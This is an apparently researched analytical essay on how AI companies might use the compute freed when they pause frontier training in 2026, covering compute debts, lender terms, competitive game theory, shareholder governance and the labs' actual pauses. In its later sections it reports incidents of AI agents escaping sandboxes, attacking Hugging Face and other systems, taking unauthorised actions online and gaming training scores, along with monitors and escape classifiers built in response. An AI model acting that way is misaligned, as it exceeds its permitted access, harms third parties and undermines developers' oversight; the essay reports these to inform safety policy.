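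Amodei made a similar point in a message on the day the shares began trading, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He said the company would pace its training for as long as safety required, would "not bend to either business or political pressure", and was in a stronger financial position to do so. A chief executive's promise on listing day is weak evidence of what the company will do under pressure, but the balance sheet is better evidence that the financial pressure was small in November.

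A long pause would be different, because Anthropic's costs are much more certain than its revenue. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service, while Anthropic had committed to minimum purchases of about $265.6 billion, nearly 25 times as much, not counting equipment leases. Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering lower rates to businesses that sign multi-year deals with minimum payments.

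Anthropic's revenue would also have to grow to cover the coming year's compute commitments. At the end-of-October rate, it has about $66 billion a year left after partner fees and marketing, less than the $70.7 billion it has committed. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its cash can cover a gap for a good while, but not through 2030 if revenue doesn't grow. In a pause of a year or more, with rivals releasing better models, managers would have good reason to protect revenue, and c would start to rise well before the money ran out.

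### A lab with less cash, and a lab inside Google

OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, or $5.2 billion every six weeks, most of it with Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. In February, its revenue had just passed a rate of $25 billion a year, or $2.9 billion every six weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Revenue has presumably grown since, so the two figures don't measure the gap over the whole year. But OpenAI entered 2026 planning to spend far more on servers than customers were paying it, and investors have to cover the difference. OpenAI has confidentially filed for a public share sale but will not hold it in 2026.

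OpenAI does not publish its cash balance, so consider an imaginary lab with the same server bill and $6 billion in the bank. Every six weeks, it takes in $3 billion after paying for everything except servers, and loses $2.2 billion once the server bill is paid. It runs out of money in about 16 weeks. If it pauses a training run and earns an extra $0.7 billion every six weeks from the freed chips, its cash lasts 24 weeks. The extra two months could let it raise money without having to accept whatever terms investors offer. A lab in that position would find it very hard to give the chips to safety researchers, and even a short pause would put it under pressure that Anthropic didn't face.

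Some suppliers appear to want more than OpenAI's own promise to pay. The Information reported an $18 billion snag in the financing of OpenAI's custom chips, with Broadcom refusing to finance production until Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40% of the chips.

Google is at the other extreme because it can pay for its AI chips out of a profitable advertising and cloud business. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* contrasts companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, which have plenty of money and long credit histories, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which have to rely on others for computing power. Forlini reports that Google may even provide Anthropic, a competitor, with up to $20 billion in infrastructure financing. For Google, c should be very close to 1, so there is almost no cash argument for selling freed compute.

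Google might still sell the compute freed by a training pause, even though it doesn't need the cash. It runs one of the largest cloud businesses in the world, with a sales force and waiting customers, and Anthropic alone has committed about $121 billion to it. Google could therefore rent its freed chips to outside companies with less effort than almost any other AI developer, and its managers would have to decide deliberately to forgo that revenue.

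### From the lenders to the lab

Much of the hardware in these contracts belongs to companies that borrowed money to buy it. Epoch AI traced the financing for one group of Google chips, enough to draw more than a gigawatt of power. AI XPV Platform exists only to buy the racks of chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. It arranged to borrow $34.5 billion in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive, and it repays the lenders from Anthropic's rent.

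| Debt | Interest rate | Protection for lenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Paid before the 8.5% debt, with Broadcom's support |
| $24 billion | 5.75% | Paid before the 8.5% debt, with Broadcom's support |
| $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Racks and rent only, after the other lenders |

If AI XPV repays the full $34.5 billion evenly over five years, it needs $6.9 billion a year. Interest on the 5.75% and 8.5% debt adds almost $1.8 billion in the first year. To cover both, Anthropic's rent has to bring in at least $1 billion every six weeks, and the lenders have no reason to accept less just because Anthropic has chosen to train more slowly.

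The data centres are also financed with debt. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites for Anthropic that Epoch AI describes, project companies owned by the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to build data centres, which comes to $248 million a year in interest. TeraWulf leases the buildings to Fluidstack, a cloud company, for an initial term of ten years, with rent starting as each building is ready. Fluidstack then charges Anthropic. TeraWulf needs Fluidstack's rent to pay its lenders, and Fluidstack needs Anthropic's payments to cover the rent, so neither company can easily let Anthropic pause its payments.

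Other leases last even longer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year TeraWulf lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. It also lists a multi-year deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave announced the deal in a press release but left it out of its filings with the US securities regulator, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how firmly the deal binds Anthropic. The larger cloud companies are exposed too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly half of the $2 trillion in orders that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have yet to fulfil.

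All this debt leaves little room to change the rent, but the lenders care only that it is paid. The terms Epoch AI describes don't require Anthropic to use the racks for paying customers, so it could run alignment experiments on all of them as long as it pays the rent on time.

If Anthropic stopped paying, the chips would probably go to someone else. Broadcom could take over the AI XPV lease or have the racks sold, and would then cover most of what the protected lenders were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. At Lake Mariner, Google could pay Fluidstack's missed rent and assume its lease. A lab that paused until it went bankrupt would therefore lose its capacity to its suppliers, one of which is also a rival developer.

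Lenders have more influence when a company needs its next loan. On October 26 Broadcom announced that Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone would provide $63 billion for more chips that Anthropic will lease from 2027. About $43.5 billion of it is senior debt, which the borrower repays first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months persuading the nervous banks, which obtained higher interest rates and further assurances about Broadcom's guarantee.

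That guarantee covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion. The lenders therefore have a stake in Anthropic's future revenue, and a long pause could make them more cautious about lending again. On a $63 billion loan repaid evenly over five years, one extra percentage point of interest would cost about $1.6 billion in total, more than the cautious estimate of what the freed chips could earn in six weeks. Anthropic might want to show lenders strong sales during a pause for that reason alone, though with $250 billion on hand it can afford to wait before borrowing again.

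One of Anthropic's agreements ties its borrowing costs directly to its revenue. Since March 2026 it has been able to cover some of its quarterly lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares. UA.News gives the standard interest rate as 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may be able to convert the notes at 85% of the market share price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost another $1.7 billion a year. Under this agreement, a fall in sales would make the fixed bills harder to pay. But the notes are optional, and a company with so much cash has little reason to borrow at 9%.

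Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion portions that each depend on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity, according to Mint. This encourages Anthropic to keep taking delivery of chips during a pause, which adds to the capacity it has to find a use for.

### SpaceX rented its training sites to a competitor

SpaceX's lease to Anthropic is a precedent for renting training capacity to a rival. SpaceX built the Colossus and Colossus II data centres for its own AI unit, then agreed in May 2026 to let Anthropic use capacity at both for $1.25 billion a month. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a three-year term.

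By September, the arrangement's possible total had grown to $84.5 billion, according to Anthropic's draft prospectus. By late October it was $120.5 billion, with a monthly rate of $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. At that rate, SpaceX would receive about $4.3 billion every six weeks and would not have to find users for the models that run on its chips.

SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II when it rented out the chips, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), so a safety pause was not the reason for the deal. The deal shows that a developer will rent capacity built for its own models to a direct competitor if the price is good enough, and that the two can agree on terms that let the owner take the chips back. It doesn't show how a developer would behave if it had stopped training for safety reasons and the tenant had not.

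Leasing on these terms makes more sense in a pause of six months or longer, when the owner knows that it will not need the cluster soon, than in a short one. Either side must give 90 days' notice to end the lease, so an owner that rented out its chips at the start of a six-week delay could not get them back in time to begin the postponed run. A tenant would probably also pay much less for capacity that it had to return after six weeks, since it would need to move its own work on and off the chips.

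SpaceX could also make the decision on its own because it controlled the data centres. Anthropic rents most of its capacity, and a tenant usually needs the owner's consent to sublet. Amazon and Google might refuse or prefer to find the new customer themselves. Anthropic can avoid that negotiation by using the freed chips to serve its own customers.

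## What rivals, customers and shareholders do to a company that pauses

A company that pauses training has to keep selling its existing models while rivals that haven't paused train better ones. Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company can use the freed compute to quickly make an ageing model more attractive, by lowering its price or raising usage limits.

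Customers without long contracts can leave a company that pauses. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Two customers still supplied about a fifth when Anthropic filed its public prospectus, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If that share held in the third quarter, they paid about $1.6 billion every six weeks. Losing both would cost Anthropic more than the $1.2 billion that the freed chips might earn on the cautious estimate.

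Anthropic also depends on competitors to reach its customers. Sales through large technology partners made up 47% of its 2025 revenue, and Anthropic warned that these partners could compete with it directly, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. A business that buys Claude through Google's cloud can try Google's Gemini models without finding a new supplier, although it has to retest any software built around Claude.

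Most of this danger comes after the pause. Pretraining takes weeks or months, and RL training and safety testing follow. If a run starts in January instead of November, customers won't notice until the finished model reaches them late. By then the freed chips will be training models again. Selling extra inference during the pause can protect later sales only if its effect lasts, for example because customers sign annual contracts or build more of their software around Claude.

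### The profitable months after a release

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in June 2026 that AI companies recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release (quoted in Willison, 2026). Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay cuts into the time a company has to recoup that cost. Ball was criticising government limits on access to new models, which hold back a model that the company has already paid to train.

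A training pause delays a company's spending as well as its release, but the company can still lose some of its most profitable weeks. Suppose it expects to release a model 13 weeks before a rival matches it, and it earns $1 billion a week while ahead and $0.4 billion a week otherwise. If it delays by six weeks and the rival doesn't, it leads for only seven weeks and loses 6 × $0.6 billion, or $3.6 billion. If the rival also delays by six weeks, the company still leads for 13 weeks but receives the money later.

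Ball's argument also applies to the models already on sale. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to the technology newsletter Tech Trenches. The postponed run would have started that month, so its chips became free when Anthropic's newest models were likely to be most profitable. A company in this position has good reason to sell as much as it can now and leave safety experiments for later, unless it needs their results for the next training run.

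As the models age, the company can use freed compute to compete in other ways:

- It can cut prices, which requires more capacity if customers respond by using the models more.
- It can answer faster by giving each group of chips fewer requests at once. Halving the number could require up to twice as many chips for the same traffic.
- It can raise usage limits or let the model reason for longer before it answers, which often produces better answers from the same model.

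A company would probably try the other two options before cutting prices for everyone. Longer reasoning is particularly useful during a pause because it provides some of the improvement a new model would have brought.

How much revenue a company loses as its models age is uncertain. Reuters journalists Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. But according to an analysis in Hindustan Times, slower progress would barely reduce Anthropic's revenue, because its models are already capable enough for the businesses that provide most of its income.

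Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some support to both views. It held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But its revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. Growth slowed only in the third quarter, when the models it was selling had, in thezvi's view, slipped relative to OpenAI's. Customers can apparently manage without a company's best model as long as the models it sells compare well with those of its rivals. A company that pauses alone is more likely to fall behind its rivals in this way than one that pauses when everyone does.

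### A game between two companies

Two companies pause at the same time, and each has the same amount of freed compute. Each must choose whether to use it for customers or for safety research, without knowing what the other will do. Four quantities, in billions of dollars, determine the result:

- *g* = 0.6 is the profit a company makes from new business if it serves customers.
- *t* = 0.4 is the additional profit it makes by taking customers from the other company, which loses the same amount.
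- *v* = 0.7 is what a company's own safety research is worth to it, including customers' trust and its managers' concern about the risks.
- *w* = 0.3 is what that research is worth to the other company, which can use published results and also benefits if the industry has fewer accidents.

These values are invented, but *g* and *t* add up to $1 billion, about what remains of the cautious $1.2 billion estimate after selling costs.

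| | B serves customers | B does safety research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A serves customers** | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.3, B gets 0.3 |
| **A does safety research** | A gets 0.3, B gets 1.3 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

If company A serves customers while company B does safety research, A gets 0.6 from new business, 0.4 from customers it takes from B and 0.3 from B's research, for a total of 1.3. B gets 0.7 from its research but loses 0.4 when customers leave for A, for a total of 0.3. If both serve customers, neither gains business from the other on balance, and each gets 0.6.

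Whatever B does, A gains 0.3 by choosing customers, and the same is true of B. Both therefore serve customers and get 0.6 each, although they would have had 1.0 each if both had chosen safety research. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here whenever

*g* + *t* > *v* and *v* + *w* > *g*

The first condition makes serving customers the better choice for each company separately, and the second makes safety research better for the two together. If managers valued safety research at more than *g* + *t*, both companies would choose it without a rule. If they valued it at less than *g* − *w*, both would serve customers and neither would regret it.

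A rule that binds both companies can change the outcome. If the law makes both use freed compute for safety research, each gets $1.0 billion. If it reserves only half of that compute for safety research, each gets $0.8 billion, provided the payoffs change in proportion. A fine of more than $0.3 billion for using freed compute to serve customers would also work, because a company gains only $0.3 billion by doing so. But a rule that applies only to A leaves A with $0.3 billion and B with $1.3 billion, so A has reason to oppose it.

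The companies could also promise each other to choose safety, but either could gain 0.3 by breaking the promise. If a breach ended cooperation for good, the company that broke the promise would lose 0.4 in every later pause. Keeping the promise is then the better choice only if, after each pause, there is at least a 43% chance of another. Each company must also be able to see how the other is using its chips, and Anthropic, for one, does not publish how it divides its compute. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to serve fewer customers are agreeing to restrict output. Amodei has proposed a legal waiver so that AI companies can discuss slowing down without antitrust concerns.

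If A pauses alone, it has to keep its customers from leaving for a company that is developing a better model. Suppose this raises the amount of business at stake, *t*, from 0.4 to 0.7. Serving customers is then worth 1.3 to A, nearly twice as much as safety research. A common pause removes that threat, but with no better models to offer, companies compete harder on price, speed and usage limits, all of which freed compute can improve. In the example, a common pause makes safety research the better choice only if *t* drops below 0.1 or *g* falls as well. *g* could well fall, because both companies would be adding capacity and pushing prices down. If both *g* and *t* fell to 0.3, the two companies would choose safety research without a rule.

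Developers outside the pause can still take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hindustan Times notes that makers of open models, which anyone can download and run, already win business from the two companies by being cheaper. A pause might even help both companies if those developers also had to slow down.

AI companies use similar reasoning when they decide whether to pause at all. Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In June, Anthropic said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It then unilaterally delayed a run in November. Perhaps its managers valued safety more than these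 statements implied, or perhaps a six-week delay did the company little harm.

### What Anthropic's shareholders can demand

In its public prospectus, quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also said they could affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic specifically warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. In an earlier draft, Anthropic said the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

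John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told Hindustan Times that warnings like these limit a company's liability for securities fraud. Shareholders who bought after reading them would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had hidden the cost of its safety work.

Shareholders can't easily replace the managers either. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

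On a seven-member board, Anthropic's trust chooses four directors and shareholders elect three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. As long as the co-founders vote together, outside investors cannot remove any director for giving freed compute to safety researchers. The trust could remove a majority of the board, although thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

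Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video models, which it considered commercially attractive, so that it could direct the compute to research and safety. This is a useful precedent for a pause, but "research" here includes work on making models more capable. The duty to balance different interests doesn't set a minimum for safety compute, so the founders are free to give all the freed chips to either customers or safety researchers.

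Anthropic and its founders also have reasons to care about the company's share price. A high price makes it cheaper to raise money and easier to recruit staff with shares. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal stake, but the charities also receive less if the price falls. The company reports its results every quarter, so serving customers during a pause adds revenue to the next report, while the benefits of a safety experiment may never appear in the accounts.

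OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune on September 12 that the company no longer planned to list in 2026. He said that, with everything happening in AI safety, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times was sceptical, because OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027, and took the remark as a dig at Anthropic, which was preparing its own listing. Staying private would spare OpenAI daily stock-market reactions during a pause, but it would still need investors to cover its spending on servers.

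### How the shares moved when Anthropic announced the delay

Investors did not obviously object to Anthropic's delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement on November 30. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9% on the day.

Several other things were pushing the price up:

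- The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares.
- Several investment banks had begun recommending the stock. Baird did so the same day, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.
- The price had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters, as CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) reports. CFi.CN also says that Amodei's safety proposals reassured some investors.
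- Shares in other AI companies were recovering too, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, which classed the delay itself as neutral news.

The rise had also begun earlier, with a gain of about 11% on the previous Friday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). The delay was not entirely new to investors either, because Anthropic's October prospectus had disclosed a postponement of more than a month. With so many other influences on the share price, a 15.9% rise could easily hide a fall of a few per cent caused by the delay.

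Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* puts the company's value at close to $2 trillion at a share price of $111.53, which implies about 18 billion shares. The day's rise therefore added about $260 billion, more than 200 times what the freed chips might earn in six weeks on the cautious estimate. Shareholders have little reason to care about that revenue itself, and extra serving matters to them mainly as a sign that Anthropic will keep growing and stay competitive. HSBC, which was less enthusiastic than other banks, warned about competition and the size of Anthropic's compute commitments, according to Al Bayan's *سهم «أنثروبيك» يواصل الارتفاع ويتداول أعلى 111 دولاراً*. A long pause by Anthropic alone would make both problems worse.

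### Can safety research pay for itself?

Safety work may attract customers as well as cost money. Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to the company's brand and warns that failures could damage business customers' trust. In the two-company game, customers who reward safety raise *v*, and an increase of more than 0.3 would make safety research the better choice even if the other company served customers.

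But customers will mostly reward the safety they can observe. A business notices if an AI agent deletes its files or leaks its data, but it has much less evidence about whether an AI company understands how a future model might deceive its developers. Commercial incentives could therefore move some freed compute into safety work while leaving little for the research that matters most for later models.

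Some people argue that a company that pauses alone will lose customers and then have less to spend on safety research. Its researchers may also be left studying models well behind the frontier while less careful companies build the most capable ones. On this view, using the freed compute to serve paying customers protects future safety work.

The argument is fairly strong for a long pause or a company short of cash, but weak for Anthropic's six weeks. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic said that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. At that share, and at its first-half rate of research spending, its safety compute would cost roughly $0.7 billion a year. Anthropic's cash could cover that for a very long time even if sales fell. The danger comes from its compute commitments, which are about a hundred times that cost over the coming year and could eventually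 bankrupt the company, ending its safety team's work too.

The argument also depends on money from customers reaching the safety team. If 66% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research and internal use, and 6% of that goes to safety, safety gets about 4 cents of each dollar spent on compute. If Anthropic sold the freed chip time for $1 billion after selling costs and spent it all on compute in the usual proportions, safety researchers would get about $40 million worth of chip time. If Anthropic gave them the freed chips directly, they would get $520 million worth.

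## Where the compute went in the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026. They explained in detail what they had stopped and why, but said much less about how they used the freed compute. The available evidence does not establish whether it went to paying customers, though it makes some uses look more likely than others.

### OpenAI's two-week pause in August

OpenAI paused for two reasons. During an evaluation, its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls this level of ability "Critical". Fortune (2026) reported that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached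 that level, and that the company had never before paused development over safety.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face incident by immediately stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it published the statement, its largest planned RL run and many workloads involving Astra or cyber research were still on hold.

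Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence that the largest run would be safe. OpenAI mentioned no interruption to the products it was already selling. But it told the administration that it planned to delay the release of Astra, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI did not explain how it used the chips during those two weeks. Chips that produce RL attempts are the easiest to switch to customers' requests, but OpenAI had paused the training to rebuild the environments in which those chips worked. Its engineers were isolating workloads from each other and from the internet, and removing shared services that an attacker could exploit. A cluster undergoing that work is a poor place to put customers' data, so some of the chips may have sat idle. OpenAI said that the security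 work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is consistent with both idle chips and researchers waiting for access.

The hold on the largest run may have freed no chips in August. Holding a run that has not begun frees chips only from the day it would have started, and OpenAI did not give that date.

The one priority rule OpenAI announced was that safety and alignment workloads would move first to the new, more secure environments. This gives safety researchers first access while secure capacity is scarce, but it does not determine how much capacity they get. If their workloads are small, OpenAI could move them all in a few days and give the rest of the secure capacity to capability research. The rule also applies only among research workloads, so it does not affect how OpenAI divides chips between research and customers.

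The company described "substantial engineering work" but did not say how many people it had moved to it. It did describe a new duty for existing staff in the safety, security and research teams. When the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. These pauses could free chips at any moment, but for periods too short and unpredictable to sell. The monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers, so part of any capacity OpenAI freed in August would soon have had a permanent use.

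OpenAI paused again in September. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety and security work, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The September pause sounds broader than the August one, which left some evaluations running. The disadvantage OpenAI describes is a reason to think it did not believe extra serving fully made up for the lost training time.

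### Anthropic's pause in higher-risk training

Anthropic's first pause also followed security incidents. On July 30 the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

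Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It had also paused "higher-risk RL environments" for several weeks. An RL environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a method for scoring the results. During those weeks, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that detects when a model is trying to break out. It then returned most of the environments to training, but some were still awaiting human review or a better version of the classifier.

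It is hard to tell how much compute this freed. Anthropic wrote that "the majority of RL has resumed", which could mean that it had stopped most of its RL training or only that most of the paused part was running again. If only a few environments were paused, the same training run could have continued with tasks from the others and freed no chips.

Two earlier interruptions at Anthropic show why a safety measure need not free any compute. In February, the company discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its scoring. It went back to an earlier checkpoint and had to use more chip time to repeat those three days of training. In April, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the software behind them. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments and took those out until they had fixed them.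 Training can continue on the working environments during such a freeze.

Anthropic did describe one use of chips for safety. It deliberately trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real RL environments that allowed cheating, to learn how this affects a model's behaviour. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, which Anthropic's released models did not do to the same degree. Training a model of that size takes a lot of compute, and a safety team could run this sort of experiment on freed RL chips. But Anthropic did not connect the experiment to the pause, and it may have used chips that the safety team already had.

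Customers could use the released models throughout the pause. Anthropic's next major release, Claude Opus 5.5, arrived on September 22, about three weeks after the statement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company's accounts provide indirect evidence about serving. They show that it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the quarter that included this pause, so whatever compute the pause freed was evidently not enough to make those purchases unnecessary. Anthropic may still have bought less during the pause than it otherwise would have, but a quarterly total cannot show that.

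### The delay Amodei announced in November

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had made the case for slowing down. One reason was that AI was advancing much faster because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which convinced him that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers within 6 to 12 months.

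When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei asked what anyone would do with the extra time, since models were then too weak to be useful for studying deception or loss of control. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models a "gold mine" for such research and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. These experiments need chips as well as time, so if he is right, a pause is less valuable when safety researchers get no extra compute.

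The essay proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In the second essay, on November 30, Amodei added an outline for legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
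- a speed limit on AI that improves itself
- limits on how fast the most capable models advance

He presented Anthropic's own measures, including the delay to pretraining, as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

By his account, Anthropic delayed because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could provide at the time, and no incident prompted the delay. In its October prospectus, the company gave a narrower reason, which was to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. This affects the chips because better protection can require rebuilding the clusters, as it did at OpenAI.

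Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It also plans to move more of its research into similar environments. If it built those clusters from chips reserved for the postponed run, part of the freed compute could not serve anyone during the changeover. Anthropic has also been using Claude to help write replacements for software from outside suppliers, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. That work uses some inference, but the amount could be trivial compared with a pretraining run.

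Anthropic's pretraining delay did not change the availability of its current models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on November 9. But Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays". Anthropic could therefore use the freed chips to serve more requests for models already on sale, but not to release a new one sooner.

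Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model during that time, once the company has cleared it for internal use. This gives them a head start with the best model but not necessarily more chips, because capability researchers can keep running their experiments on the same hardware with an older model.

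### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial. The AI Futures Project instead measured the delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and Lifland reports that its modelling gives a median of only two to three days. He adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

The estimate comes from a computer model the group uses to project how different policies change when AI reaches certain abilities. The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays the pretraining run but continues its other research and development. The group describes its results for related policies as the middle of wide, highly uncertain ranges, and the estimate of two to three days calls for the same caution.

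A simple calculation, which is not the group's own, helps explain why a six-week delay can set research back by much less than six weeks. Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they already have, so if the delayed model would have made them 6% more productive, they lose 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. The loss would be larger if the new model were a bigger improvement, or if it were itself the model with the dangerous abilities.

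The same group expects waiting periods like Anthropic's 14-day rule to have more effect than the postponed run. A waiting period applies to each new model, while the postponement delays only one run. If Anthropic kept to its rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the group's forecasting model projects that it would delay the point at which AI can fully automate AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the point at which it can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the first delay would grow to about two months and the second to between three and a half and five months.

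If postponing the run delays progress by only a few days, how Anthropic uses the freed chips may matter more than the postponement. Capability researchers with thousands of extra chips might quite easily make up two or three days of progress. If the chips went to customers instead, the delay would be closer to the full length of the postponement, though the research that continued would still shorten it.

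### What the staff moves reveal about the chips

Anthropic has disclosed far more about its staff than about its chips. Mathur reports that by the end of November it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety work, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference. More than 100 others are following them, including some of its senior technical leaders. This is good evidence that Anthropic gave safety a higher priority, because experienced engineers are scarce and moving them will weaken their old teams.

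The moves also make some uses of the chips more likely. With fewer pretraining and RL researchers, Anthropic has fewer people to design capability experiments for spare capacity. The enlarged safety teams will want compute, although repairing access controls takes very little. The company also took people from the inference teams, which would do much of the work of preparing a training cluster for customers. This is a reason to doubt that it planned a large conversion, but only a small one, because Anthropic already switches chips between training and inference routinely.

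Anthropic's experience in the spring shows why staff numbers shouldn't be given too much weight. As part of a security effort that began in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work. These moves came months before the August pause, though the two are sometimes easy to confuse. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. Moving the product engineers evidently did little harm to customer service, and a company can shift staff towards safety while using more and more compute to serve customers.

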